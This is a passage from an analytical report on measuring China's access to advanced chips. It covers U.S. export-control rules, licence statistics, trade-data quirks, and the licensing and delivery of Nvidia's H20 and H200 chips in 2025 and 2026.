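Much of the difference is equipment shipped from Southeast Asia. China's equipment imports from Singapore rose more than 17 percent in 2025 to $5.7 billion, and those from Malaysia more than doubled to $3.4 billion. Charles Shi, an analyst at Needham & Co, attributed the increase mainly to American toolmakers expanding there. Lam is building capacity in Malaysia, and Applied Materials and KLA manufacture in Singapore.

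Even if every tool from Singapore and Malaysia came from an American company, the three countries together would account for only $11.1 billion, about $8 billion less than the toolmakers' revenue. Maintenance, spare parts and software probably make up part of that difference, since customs may record parts under other codes and does not record services. The companies also have plants in other countries, and their financial years do not match the calendar year.

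The U.S. origin share of chip imports jumped in 2025 largely because importers changed the origin they declared, whereas toolmakers actually moved production. Geopolitechs estimated in April 2025 that American toolmakers still did 60 to 70 percent of their production in the United States. If they had supplied China in that proportion, China's direct tool imports from the United States would have been roughly $11 billion to $13 billion, not $2 billion. Either the estimate was too high, or the companies now supply China mostly from their Asian plants and use the American ones for other customers. Shi's account supports the second explanation, since he said the expansion in Southeast Asia was meant to serve customers outside the United States better.

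## Changes in U.S. export policy

CSET's third metric, changes in export policy, covers events that trade figures miss or show late, such as a ban on sales that no one has made yet or permission for sales that no buyer wants. CSET's scheme gave these changes no weight. An analyst can partly fix this by recording every rule in the same form and estimating how much trade it affects.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an agency of the Commerce Department, issues most U.S. rules on chips. It amends the Export Administration Regulations and publishes the amendments in the Federal Register, the U.S. government's official journal.

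### Recording each rule in the same form

An export rule's effect on China's access to chips depends mostly on which items and buyers it covers, how far it applies to foreign-made goods, how officials treat licence applications, and when it takes effect. The table lists these details for the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), which made it possible for Nvidia to sell the H200 in China.

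| Fact | Rule of January 2026 |
|---|---|
| Items | Chips with total processing performance below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second, already on sale in the United States |
| Buyers | End users in China and Macau |
| Reach | Exports from the United States only |
| Licensing stance | Case by case, if the exporter meets certain conditions; before that, a presumption of denial |
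| Effective date | 15 January 2026 |

Total processing performance is the regulations' measure of a chip's computing speed. Under case-by-case review, officials weigh each application on its merits. Under a presumption of denial, they refuse applications by default, although the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025) notes that they may still approve individual ones.

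Under the rule in the "reach" row, the easier review applies only to chips that first enter the United States, where an independent laboratory tests a sample. Nvidia has the H200 made in Taiwan, and H200s shipped directly from there to China still face a presumption of denial. The conditions also limit a company's shipments of a product to China and Macau to half the number of units it ships to American customers.

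A record of restricted buyers needs more than a count of names on the Entity List. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Annual Report to Congress* for fiscal 2025 puts additions to the list that year at 142, while the Congressional Research Service counts 65 Chinese organisations in the March and September rounds. Those organisations could range from a large server maker to a trading company with a rented office. Coverage can also grow without any new names. Under the Affiliates Rule of September 2025, any company at least 50 percent owned by listed organisations faces the same restrictions as its owners.

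Policy changes are also hard to date, because BIS may publish a rule and never enforce it. The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 proposed a worldwide licensing system for AI chips. BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, but did not formally repeal it until November 2026. An index built only from the Federal Register would have counted the rule as a restriction for 22 months and missed the licence requirement for Nvidia's H20, which BIS imposed by letter. The Congressional Research Service dates that requirement to May 2025 in one table, but the company filing it cites is from April.

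### Estimating the trade a rule touches

Sales from before a rule give a rough idea of its size:

trade touched = yearly sales to China × share made up of covered items × share going to covered buyers × share within U.S. reach

Suppose foreign companies sold China $12 billion of data-centre chips in the year before a new rule. Chips above the rule's performance limit made up 75 percent of that, or $9 billion. The rule covers every buyer in China, and U.S. law applies to 90 percent of these chips by value, so the rule affects $8.1 billion of trade.

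The licensing stance affects how much of the $8.1 billion China is likely to lose. The expected loss is $7.7 billion if officials presume denial and approve 5 percent by value, and $3.2 billion if they review applications case by case and approve 60 percent. The full $8.1 billion would have been only 1.9 percent of China's chip imports in 2025.

The estimate can be too high if buyers stockpile before a rule takes effect, as they often do. If quarterly sales in the example were normally $2.5 billion and rose to $4.5 billion because of stockpiling, normal annual sales would be $10 billion, and the trade affected would fall to $6.75 billion. The estimate can also be too high if sellers redesign their products. After the October 2022 controls on its A100 and H100, Nvidia slowed the link between chips from 600 to 400 gigabytes per second and sold China the A800 and H800 instead. If sales of redesigned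 chips replace half of the lost sales, the loss falls from $7.7 billion to about $3.8 billion.

Rules also overlap. A Huawei order for an AI accelerator falls under both the Entity List and the controls on advanced chips, so adding up the orders covered by each rule would count it twice, and repealing only one rule would leave it restricted.

The method works worst for relaxations of export controls. Nvidia had never been free to sell the H200 in China, so an estimate based on sales before January 2026 would put the affected trade at about zero. The volume cap and the approved quantities are better starting points for a relaxation, as long as the analyst treats them as upper limits.

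### When a chip made in Taiwan needs a U.S. licence

The United States can require a licence for a chip that never enters its territory, depending on what the chip contains, how it was made and who will receive it.

An exporter first has to establish whether the chip counts as American. U.S. export law applies to American-made goods anywhere in the world, and may still apply after they are finished abroad. U.S. export rules don't use the substantial-transformation test that China's customs applies. In February 2026 the toolmaker Applied Materials agreed to pay about $252 million over tools it had partly made in the United States, finished in South Korea and shipped to a customer on the Entity List. Its compliance staff had wrongly applied the substantial-transformation test, according to Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year-in-Review and 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026), a law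 firm's review.

A chip that a Taiwanese fab makes from scratch is foreign, but the minimum U.S.-content rule, known as de minimis, puts a foreign product under U.S. law if controlled American content exceeds a certain share of its value. The limit is 25 percent for most destinations, according to Shipping Solutions, an export-software vendor, and zero for some sensitive goods. The Bureau of Industry and Security tells exporters to count only the American parts that would themselves need a licence for the destination. For example, a $1,000 circuit board sold by a Taiwanese company to Shanghai might contain $400 of American parts, of which only $200 worth would need a licence for China. The controlled share would be 20 percent, so the rule would not apply. A bare chip contains few American parts, so the rule rarely applies to one.

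The foreign direct product rule looks at production instead. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *§ 734.9 Foreign-Direct Product (FDP) Rules*, in the version of November 2024, covers foreign items that are the direct product of specified American technology or software. It also covers items from a plant if one of the plant's "major components" is such a product. A major component is any equipment essential to production, including test equipment, so one American etching machine can be enough. Nearly every modern fab in Taiwan has one. In practice, then, the answer usually depends on the product and the buyer:

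- For Huawei and other companies with the same mark on the Entity List, the rule covers even simple items. The seller must know that the company is a party to the deal or that the item will go into its products.
- For advanced computing chips, the rule covers any buyer in China and any company with its headquarters there, wherever the chips are going.

To determine whether a chip that falls under U.S. law needs a licence, the exporter has to check the chip's classification, destination, use and buyer, and whether an exception applies. Four cases show how the rules combine for chips from a Taiwanese fab that uses American tools.

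| Chip | Buyer and route | U.S. licence? |
|---|---|---|
| Simple controller | Chinese washing-machine maker, from Taiwan | Normally no |
| Same controller | Huawei, from Taiwan | Yes |
| H200-class accelerator | Any buyer in China, from Taiwan | Yes, with a presumption of denial |
| H200-class accelerator | Buyer in China, through the United States | Yes, case by case if the conditions are met |

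The United States added Huawei to its Entity List in 2019, but the restrictions did not cover most Taiwanese chips. The wider direct product rule that closed this gap took effect on 17 August 2020, according to a Bureau of Industry and Security FAQ.

BIS has applied this rule to products made in Germany. Two German subsidiaries of Bosch made sensors and car software using equipment and microcontrollers that were direct products of U.S. technology. Bosch needed licences for these products because it knew that Huawei or its affiliates would be end users. In June 2026 BIS fined Bosch about $36 million.

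The rule also depends on what the factory knows about its customer. Huawei got around it by having other design firms order its Ascend AI chips from TSMC, the Congressional Research Service reports. A due-diligence rule of January 2025 therefore requires factories to presume that certain advanced logic chips are restricted AI chips unless the designer is on an approved or authorised list or the factory can show otherwise. A new rule in November 2026 narrowed the ways to overcome that presumption.

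### The changes since 2019

The Congressional Research Service lists the main rules from October 2022 to September 2025, with their Federal Register references. They include the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) and *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024). The table also includes the Huawei measures and changes since September 2025.

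| Date | Change | Effect on access | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2019 | Huawei joins the Entity List | Tighter | In force |
| August 2020 | Direct product rule for Huawei widens to most foreign-made chips | Tighter | In force |
| October 2022 | Controls on advanced chips, supercomputers and chipmaking tools for all of China | Tighter | In force, amended |
| October 2023 | New performance limits catch the A800 and H800; controls follow Chinese-owned companies abroad | Tighter | In force, amended |
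| December 2024 | Controls on high-bandwidth memory; 140 additions to the Entity List | Tighter | In force |
| January 2025 | AI Diffusion Rule | Tighter on paper | BIS never enforced it and has repealed most of it |
| January 2025 | Due-diligence rule for fabs and packaging plants | Tighter | In force, stricter since November 2026 |
| April–August 2025 | BIS requires licences for the H20, then grants some | Tighter, then looser | Licence still needed |
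| September 2025 | Samsung and SK Hynix plants in China lose standing permission to receive U.S. tools | Tighter from 31 December | Licences needed |
| September 2025 | Affiliates Rule | Tighter | Suspended |
| November 2025 | One-year suspension of the Affiliates Rule | Looser | Extended on 9 November 2026 to 10 January 2027 |
| January 2026 | H200 and similar chips move to case-by-case review | Looser | In force |
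| November 2026 | Licences for data centres abroad that serve Chinese companies | Tighter | In force since 19 November |

The Affiliates Rule applied for about six weeks before the United States suspended it during trade talks with China. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) extended that suspension by two months. At the same time, China extended its own suspension of export controls on 16 American organisations, also by two months. Its commerce ministry tied that decision to the talks, according to Xinhua's *China extends suspension of export controls on 16 U.S. entities* (2026). Either government could bring its rule back at short notice, so an index should record these restrictions as suspended rather than repealed.

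The November 2026 rule affects a kind of access that customs data cannot record at all. Since 2009 BIS had taken the view that renting out computing power was not an export, as Wiley Rein's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) explains. A Chinese company could therefore rent restricted chips in, say, Malaysia. Exporters now need a licence if they know that their chips will go into a data centre that provides Chinese-headquartered companies with more than 12 million units of total processing performance. That is about 570 chips at the top of the range that the January rule allows:

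12,000,000 ÷ 21,000 = 571

The rule also requires licences to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, except for qualifying American companies, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Data centres that already provide this much computing power to Chinese companies have 90 days to get a licence. It is too early for data on the effects.

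Bills in Congress do not belong in such a table, because most never become law. In September 2025 the Congressional Research Service listed proposals to set security standards for chips (H.R. 3447 and S. 1705), control remote access (H.R. 2683) and reward whistleblowers (S. 1473). A proposed amendment to another bill, S. 2296, would have given American buyers first refusal on advanced chips. BIS later adopted measures similar to two of these proposals by regulation, in the November rule on remote access and the January condition that exports must not delay American orders. An index that counted proposals from the day they appeared would have recorded both changes too early and would still include restrictions that do not exist.

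### What licence statistics add

Licence data show how officials apply the rules. In 2019, the data covered only a small part of American exports to China, because controls applied to less than 2 percent of those exports by CSET's count. The Huawei listing increased that coverage. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Six Years of Enhancing Scrutiny & Expanding Controls* (2024) reports that applications involving a Chinese organisation on the Entity List rose from 5 in 2018 to 1,751 in 2021.

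From 2018 to 2023, officials reviewed 3,934 of these applications. They approved 2,641, worth $335 billion, and denied, revoked or returned 1,293, worth $545 billion. The approval rate was 67 percent by number but only 38 percent by value. The average approved application was worth $127 million, and the average unsuccessful one was worth $421 million.

The values on licence applications are far larger than actual trade. Officials approved $222 billion of applications in 2021, when the United States exported $14.2 billion of semiconductors and components to mainland China. A licence generally lasts four years, the values are exporters' estimates, and companies leave many licences partly unused. The values also include goods made in other countries that the Huawei rule covered, including office furniture and exercise equipment. Some applications covered goods that Huawei would never receive,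 such as test equipment for a supplier's factory.

#### Returned applications and delays

Officials can also return an application without action, for example when the exporter has not corrected a serious gap in it. CSET's *BIS Best Data Practices Part 2* reports that including returned applications lowers China's approval rate by 20 percentage points. If officials approve 70 applications, deny 8 and return 22, the approval rate is about 90 percent of decided applications but 70 percent of all applications. A comparison over time has to use the same measure throughout. The statistics also do not show how many applications were returned as an indirect refusal rather than because of faulty paperwork.

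The annual report for fiscal 2025 has the newest overall figures, with about 30,500 license applications in calendar 2025 and an average processing time of 62 days. In fiscal 2023, BIS processed nearly 38,000 applications, approved 85 percent and took 38 days on average, according to Transport Topics' *AI Chip Export Drive Stalls Inside Commerce Department* (2026). The 2025 report's account of licensing gives no approval rate and no separate figure for China. A usable official count for China as a whole is from 2022, when BIS and other agencies reviewed 5,064 applications and denied or returned about 26 percent. FH's *US Reviewed 5,064 Export, Reexport License Applications On China In 2022* (2023) reported these figures from a speech by a commerce official.

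The average had already risen from 38 days in 2023 to 60 in 2024, so nearly all of the recorded slowdown to 62 days came before the change of administration. Critics of the current administration often compare the 62 days with the 2023 figure. Members of the Senate Banking Committee (2026) did so in a July letter to BIS, where they also blamed the loss of about a fifth of the Commerce Department's staff.

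The average may still not reflect more recent delays, because it leaves out applications that BIS has not finished, however long they have waited. If officials decided 80 of 100 applications in 50 days each and left the other 20 pending for 300 days, the published average would be 50 days. It would rise to 100 days once they closed those 20.

Exporters' accounts fit this explanation. In *Delays and Uncertainty in the Export Licensing Process*, a survey by the Washington research institute CSIS, 56 percent of respondents reported average waits of more than 180 days, and 33 percent reported waits of more than 300. By law, BIS must decide an application or refer it to the president within 90 days. The survey has only 31 substantive responses, all self-reported, and cannot separate sales to China from sales to allies. Companies with a grievance were probably more likely to reply. The US-China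 Business Council's *Stagnated US export licensing regime eroding competitiveness with China* (2026) also reports applications pending for one to two years. Most companies in its survey said similar applications used to take one to three months.

A long enough licensing delay has the same effect on access as a refusal. A Chinese server maker that needs processors for a spring product cannot use a licence that arrives in autumn, but a table of approvals and denials would still list that licence as an approval.

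#### Sales that no one applies for

Licence figures leave out sales that companies gave up without applying for a licence. BIS notes that exporters mostly apply when they expect approval, because it publishes its policy for each listed organisation. A high approval rate may mean that the rules are lenient, or that they are so strict that companies apply only for sales likely to be approved.

Approval rates and refusal counts can mislead, as the January 2026 rule shows. BIS expected about 100 more applications a year because companies are more willing to file under case-by-case review. Suppose 8 of 10 applications succeeded under the old policy and 66 of 110 succeed under the new one. The approval rate falls from 80 to 60 percent and refusals rise from 2 to 44, yet China has access to more chips.

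The same problem affects a comparison in BIS's annual report. The report lists more than 2,100 licences for Entity List companies under the Biden administration and 16 new ones in the last three quarters of 2025. Adjusted for the length of the two periods, that is a fall of about 96 percent, which is too large to dismiss. But the report doesn't give the number of applications or denials for 2025, so the fall could reflect formal refusals, unanswered applications or companies that stopped applying, all of which would reduce access.

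### What the controls did to suppliers

The best-known study of the cost to American companies is *Geopolitical Risk and Decoupling* (2024), by Crosignani, Han, Macchiavelli and colleagues, which the Federal Reserve Bank of New York published. It tracks American suppliers whose Chinese customers came under export controls. These suppliers became more likely to end relationships with Chinese customers, including those the controls did not target. Their shares did worse than expected, for a combined loss of about $130 billion in market value, and their profits, employment and the bank lending to them fell. The study found no evidence that they replaced the lost customers with new ones in the United States or allied countries.

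The study covers controlled goods of all kinds, so the $130 billion is not the cost of chip controls alone. It also measures share value rather than lost trade, and share prices reflect profits that investors expect over many years, so it can't be compared with a year of exports. The finding about customers that the controls did not target matters more for measuring access. If suppliers also drop buyers they may legally serve, a rule touches more trade than its text covers, and the formula for trade touched gives a figure that is too low.

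Equipment exports show an effect in the opposite direction. Direct U.S. exports of chipmaking tools to China fell 38 percent, from $6.8 billion in 2021 to $4.2 billion in 2024, according to Census data cited by the Congressional Research Service. Those figures exclude tools that American companies ship from their Asian plants, so treating the whole decline as lost access would overstate the effect of the controls.

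### Lost access or faster replacement

Supporters of tighter rules argue that China cannot yet make enough advanced chips, so each one it fails to buy leaves it with less computing power. John Moolenaar, chairman of the House Select Committee on the CCP, said in the committee's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026) that the November rule would help protect America's lead in AI. The Congressional Research Service cites reports that Beijing pressed Washington to relax its controls on high-bandwidth memory, which Chinese companies need to build accelerators. This gives the supporters' argument some weight, since Beijing would be unlikely to use its bargaining power against a control that did it no harm.

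Opponents reply that restrictions help Chinese companies take over the Chinese market. A buyer who can't get Nvidia's chips has to try Huawei's, and the revenue pays for Huawei's next design. Opponents argue that selling China somewhat older chips keeps its developers dependent on American hardware and software. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive at the time, said in May 2025 that the restrictions had cut the company's share of the Chinese market nearly in half. Huang had an obvious commercial interest in the argument, but a loss of that size is what one would expect if the argument were right.

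Supporters of the controls answer that China was trying to replace foreign chips long before the controls began. In 2014, eight years before the largest U.S. restrictions, it adopted a national plan to build a leading chip industry by 2030. It has also turned down chips that Washington was willing to let it buy. After BIS approved the H20 in 2025, Chinese authorities raised security concerns about it and effectively blacklisted another Nvidia chip designed for China. Open trade can also help China replace foreign chips faster. American exports of chipmaking tools to China roughly quintupled between 2014 and 2021, and Chinese companies used foreign tools to build the fabs that now compete with foreign suppliers.

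The opponents' best response is that wanting to replace foreign chips does not force customers to buy domestic ones. Before the controls, a Chinese cloud company had little reason to accept a slower chip with unfamiliar software. Now it may have no choice, and its engineers' work on that software makes the next domestic chip easier to sell.

China's net imports of amplifiers have fallen recently even though U.S. controls barely affect them, which suggests that China can replace foreign chips even without American restrictions. Beijing may have contributed to the fall by opening an anti-dumping investigation into American analog chips in September 2025. The fall weakens the claim that controls are the main cause of replacement in general, but it is poor evidence about accelerators, which are much harder to make and have no uncontrolled version of equal power for comparison.

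The two effects also work at different speeds. A refused shipment reduces access at once, while a new domestic chip takes years to design and produce in quantity. The evidence for an immediate loss is therefore stronger. The size of the long-term effect is unknown because no one can observe what Chinese companies would have built without the controls. For an index, sales from before a rule become a worse guide to its effect each year. If Chinese chips come to meet half of the demand in the $8.1 billion example, repealing the rule would restore perhaps $4 billion of trade, even though the rule's text had not changed.

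## Nvidia chips licensed and delivered in 2025 and 2026

Between December 2025 and May 2026, U.S. officials licensed the sale of more than 879,000 AI chips to China, but almost none had arrived by mid-July. In early 2025, Nvidia sold China $4.6 billion of AI chips in one quarter without needing a licence. Even after the U.S. government relaxes an export rule, sellers have to apply for licences, buyers have to place orders, and in this case the Chinese government has to let the chips in.

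### From the H20 to the H200

Nvidia designed the H20 for China, keeping its performance under the U.S. limits of October 2023. On 9 April 2025 the U.S. government told the company that it needed a licence to export the chip there. According to Nvidia's filings, it had sold $4.6 billion of H20s that quarter before the requirement and could not ship another $2.5 billion afterwards. Chinese demand for the H20 was therefore about $7 billion a quarter, though buyers who expected a ban had probably placed some orders early.

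The U.S. government relented in the summer of 2025. In August, Nvidia and AMD agreed to give it 15 percent of their revenue from selling the H20 and AMD's comparable MI308 in China. Some former officials objected to trading national security decisions for revenue, according to the Congressional Research Service. The service suggested that Congress might examine whether the government had the authority to take the money, a reasonable question because the U.S. Constitution forbids taxes on exports. The agreement ended up involving little money, since Nvidia sold only about $50 million of H20s in the quarter that ended in October 2025, and 15 percent of that is about $7.5 million.

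On 8 December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell China the H200, a much stronger chip. The H200 dates from 2023, and Nvidia's main product line, Blackwell, is one generation newer, according to Stanciuc's *Nvidia H200 sales to China were fast-tracked by a top US official* (2026). Blackwell chips remain banned from direct export to China. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) announced the new licensing policy on 13 January 2026. Its *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026) names AMD's MI325X alongside the H200.

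The U.S. government's share rose to 25 percent. Stanciuc describes it as a cut of Nvidia's H200 sales, but Reuters describes it as a tariff on chips that enter the United States before going on to China. The two would raise different amounts. If an H200 enters at a declared value of $20,000 and sells for $25,000, a 25 percent tariff raises $5,000, or 20 percent of the sale price. A tariff on imports is easier to defend in court than a tax on exports.

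Besides limiting volume, the licences require the Chinese buyer to have export compliance procedures, including screening of its own customers, according to a BIS statement quoted in Nextgov's *Lawmakers worry over new rule that will allow sales of Nvidia’s H200* (2026). The law firm ArentFox Schiff warns exporters in *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau* that even collecting the information for an application is burdensome. Another law firm, Mayer Brown (2026), wrote in January that it was unclear how receptive China would be to American AI imports.

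Deliveries began around July 2026 and lasted only a few months. Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, announced the halt on 17 November, saying there were no current plans to ship more licensed Hopper-generation chips, which include the H200. She did not say whether the halt was permanent, Reuters reports.

### Five counts of the same chips

A headline about "H200 sales to China" may refer to any of five quantities. The table gives the best available figure for each.

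| Count | Figure | Date of figure |
|---|---|---|
| Units the U.S. rule permits | Half the number shipped to American customers | January 2026 |
| Units U.S. officials licensed | More than 879,000, for Nvidia and AMD together | May 2026 |
| Units Chinese companies ordered | No public total | – |
| Units China's authorities let in | No public total; plans in July for perhaps fewer than 200,000 | July 2026 |
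| Units delivered to the mainland | About 10,000 each for several companies | November 2026 |

The rule limits exports of each chip to China in proportion to American sales of the same chip, so a company can't export more H200s by selling more of its newer chips in America. The number of H200s that Nvidia may send to China could therefore stop growing as American customers move on to newer chips.

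The House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026) reports that companies applied for licences to sell 3.4 million chips. Officials had approved 879,000, or about 26 percent, though some of the other applications may still have been pending. To ship all 879,000 within the volume limit, the two companies would have to ship almost 1.8 million of the same products to American customers.

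The total also roughly matches the reported allowances. By May, BIS had cleared around ten Chinese companies to buy the H200. If each had a licence for the reported maximum of 100,000 chips, together they could buy about 1 million.

Mast, the committee's chairman, had warned in January that China would probably overtake the United States in AI if it could buy Nvidia's chips freely, so he had a reason to publicise a large number. Deccan Chronicle's *US Approved Nearly 900,000 AI Chips Sales To China In Six Months* (2026) reports that all four Chinese companies highlighted in the committee's report are on the Pentagon's list of alleged military-backed companies. The committee also alleges that Nvidia proposed to sell through intermediaries that may be fronts for smuggling. If so, some of the licensed chips could have gone to buyers not named on the licences.

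Orders are the hardest figure to determine because neither Nvidia nor its customers publish them. The 3.4 million chips in the applications are a poor substitute, since a seller may apply for more than it expects to sell and two distributors may apply to supply the same customer. Nvidia's inventory is more informative because the company had to pay to make it. Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries* reported in August that Nvidia was holding around 500,000 H200s built largely for Chinese customers. But a chipmaker can also misjudge demand. Kress had said a year earlier that large H20 purchase orders never materialised.

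China's authorities have not published how many chips they let in. In July 2026 they told companies including Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek that they could buy some H200s, possibly fewer than 200,000 in total, according to The Straits Times' *China to let AI firms buy Nvidia H200s, Information says* (2026). That would be less than a quarter of the number licensed. These purchases were only planned at that point, and Beijing was still withholding approval for large-scale imports in November.

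AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026) reports that no chips had been delivered in May, and that on 14 July Jeffrey Kessler, who oversees BIS, told Congress that "very few" had been. By August, ByteDance and Tencent had each received about 10,000, according to a Financial Times report summarised in Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments* (2026). Together, these deliveries equal 2.3 percent of the licensed total. By November, several major internet companies had each received about 10,000.

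The five counts exclude more powerful chips that Chinese companies acquired in other ways. At the July hearing, Representative Bill Huizenga pressed Kessler about a possible loophole that may have let Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries buy Blackwell chips.

### Which limit holds deliveries down

Legal deliveries to the mainland can't exceed the smallest of the other four counts:

deliveries ≤ the smallest of units permitted, licensed, ordered and let in

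If U.S. officials have licensed 879,000 chips and China will let in only 200,000, deliveries would not rise if the U.S. licensed another 100,000, but they could rise by up to 100,000 if China approved that many more.

National totals can still overstate the limit on deliveries, because each company needs permission from both governments. Suppose one company has a U.S. licence for 100,000 chips and Chinese approval for 10,000, while a second has Chinese approval for 20,000 but no U.S. licence. Only 10,000 chips can legally be delivered, all to the first company, although the national totals (100,000 licensed by the U.S. and 30,000 approved by China) suggest a limit of 30,000.

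The number of licences can also grow for reasons largely unrelated to demand. In November 2026, The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* reported, citing three people with knowledge of the matter, that Kessler had pressed BIS staff in the preceding months to approve H200 exports faster. Two of them said he had in some cases told staff to approve exports over other government departments' objections.

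The sources are anonymous, and because the published records end in May, the report may concern approvals that came after the 879,000. If the account is right, an increase in approvals during those months would partly reflect how hard a senior official pushed his staff. It would be weak evidence that Chinese companies wanted more chips, and even weaker evidence that they would receive them. The pressure could not have increased deliveries much while Beijing was restricting them more than U.S. licensing was.

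### Why Beijing held the chips back

China's planning agency, the National Development and Reform Commission, must approve each H200 purchase individually, according to Tom's Hardware. The buyer must state how many chips it wants and why. Regulators have also told companies that they can send the chips to Hong Kong, which is outside the mainland's customs border.

By November, about 600,000 H200s were in storage in Hong Kong, awaiting shipment to the mainland, Reuters reported. Hong Kong is not a good substitute for the mainland because it lacks the electricity to run so many chips. An H200 can draw up to 700 watts, so running them all would take up to 420 megawatts, not counting the rest of the servers or the cooling.

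The two main reasons reported for the restrictions are protecting China's own chipmakers and cybersecurity. Chinese officials had already raised security concerns about the H20 in 2025. Protecting chipmakers seems to explain more of Beijing's handling of the H200. If officials thought the chips contained a back door, they would have little reason to let ByteDance and Tencent put 10,000 each in the mainland. Allowing a limited number makes more sense as a compromise that gives the largest AI developers some of the computing power they need and leaves domestic chipmakers most of the market. Security may still explain why officials want to know what each company will use the chips for.

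Because of these restrictions, low imports are not evidence of denied access. For example, Nvidia sold no H20 chips to customers in China from May to July 2025, because the U.S. government required a licence and Nvidia had not shipped any under one. From August to October, Washington was granting licences but Beijing was discouraging purchases, and Nvidia still sold only about $50 million worth.

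China's access to the H200 improved in January 2026, since access does not depend on purchases. Individual Chinese companies gained much less access because their own government hindered them from buying. Many of them would probably have bought more if they could, since Reuters reports that they face growing demand for AI computing power.

Supporters of export controls could fairly reply that the H200 is a poor test of what China wants, because it is an older chip that came with a U.S. tariff, American testing and checks on the buyer's customers. Beijing refused large quantities of it but might respond differently to an unrestricted offer of Blackwell chips. U.S. policy reversals in 2025 also gave Chinese officials a reason to distrust any supply that depends on a U.S. licence, so the controls may have caused some of Beijing's caution.

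Companies that keep their chips abroad are now also subject to the November 2026 rule on foreign data centres. A ByteDance data centre in Malaysia could therefore satisfy Beijing's wish to keep H200s off the mainland and still need approval from Washington. The Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026).

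### How a Taiwanese chip becomes a U.S. export

The January rule's testing condition gives Nvidia a reason to send H200s from TSMC's fabs in Taiwan to Chinese data centres through the United States, even though a direct route would be shorter. A chip sent this way appears in American trade data twice, once as an import and once as an export.

Suppose Nvidia wants to sell 10,000 H200s to a company in Shanghai. The chips fly from Taiwan to California, where the importer declares them at $20,000 each and pays the 25 percent tariff. A laboratory tests a sample. Nvidia then sells them for $25,000 each, and the exporter declares them as foreign-origin goods bound for China.

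| Trade record | Value |
|---|---|
| U.S. imports from Taiwan | $200 million |
| U.S. domestic exports to China | $0 |
| U.S. foreign-origin exports to China | $250 million |
| Chinese imports of U.S. origin | $0 |
| Chinese imports of Taiwanese origin | $250 million, plus freight and insurance |

Total U.S. exports to China rise by $250 million, although the chips were not made in the United States. The tariff may account for part of that increase if Nvidia raised its price to cover it. Comparing U.S. exports with Chinese imports would show the American share growing, while China's records by country of origin would show growth only for Taiwan.

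At the same $25,000 a chip, all 879,000 licensed chips would add about $22 billion to U.S. exports, two and a half times the value of all U.S. chip exports to the mainland in 2024. CSET's second measure could still miss all of these shipments, because accelerators on circuit boards usually count as computer parts.

By contrast, Nvidia could normally ship the H20 straight from Asia, so billions of dollars of sales to China and their later collapse both left little trace in U.S. export data. Someone relying on that data would have missed the loss of H20 sales and then, if they used the right product codes, seen the arrival of the H200 as a large gain from almost nothing.

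U.S. export control rules treat Hong Kong as part of China, according to Morrison Foerster, but U.S. trade statistics list it separately. An H200 in a Hong Kong warehouse therefore counts against a licence for China and as a U.S. export to Hong Kong, but not yet as a mainland import.

The 600,000 chips reportedly stored in Hong Kong are hard to find in the trade data. At $25,000 each they would be worth $15 billion, but U.S. exports of all goods to Hong Kong came to only $6.2 billion in August and September 2026 combined. Most of the chips may have arrived in other months, or come straight from Taiwan under the stricter licensing policy. Exporters may have declared much lower values, or the reported number may be too high.

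### What Nvidia's revenue shows

Nvidia's accounts offer a check on what officials and unnamed sources have said. The table combines the company's figures with the reports on deliveries.

| Quarter ending | Sales or deliveries to China | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| 27 April 2025 | $4.6 billion of H20s | U.S. licence requirement from 9 April |
| 27 July 2025 | No H20s | U.S. licence requirement |
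| 26 October 2025 | About $50 million of H20s | Chinese pressure on buyers |
| 25 January 2026 | No H200s | U.S. rule took effect only on 15 January |
| 26 April 2026 | No H200s | Chinese approval |
| 26 July 2026 | "Very few" H200s | Chinese approval |
| 25 October 2026 | $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper products | Chinese approval |

Kessler's testimony is consistent with these figures, because he spoke twelve days before the July quarter ended and the $2.4 billion came in the next quarter. The licence records released in November are also consistent with them, because the records stop in May, when no H200 had reached China. But someone who read "approved, not shipped" in those records in November could easily have concluded that nothing had been delivered, although Nvidia had just announced billions of dollars in sales.

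Nvidia's total revenue from China, including Hong Kong, is a much worse guide to its AI chip sales there. It was about $5.5 billion in the quarter to April 2025, $2.8 billion in the next and $3.0 billion in the one after that. The total stayed near $3 billion in the last two quarters despite almost no H20 sales, because Nvidia also sells products such as gaming processors. According to Tom's Hardware, Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, told investors that the company's share of the Chinese market had fallen from 95 percent to zero, but he can only have been referring to AI accelerators.

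At $20,000 to $30,000 each, the $2.4 billion would pay for roughly 80,000 to 120,000 H200s, but five companies with 10,000 each would account for only 50,000. Other companies may have received chips without press coverage, and some of the money may have paid for other equipment sold with the chips. Nvidia may also have counted chips that customers had bought but could not move beyond Hong Kong.

Even at the top of that range, the quarter's sales would account for only a fifth of the 600,000 chips reportedly in Hong Kong, and sales from earlier quarters add almost nothing. Most of those chips were therefore probably unsold stock that still belonged to Nvidia or its distributors, not purchases by Chinese companies.

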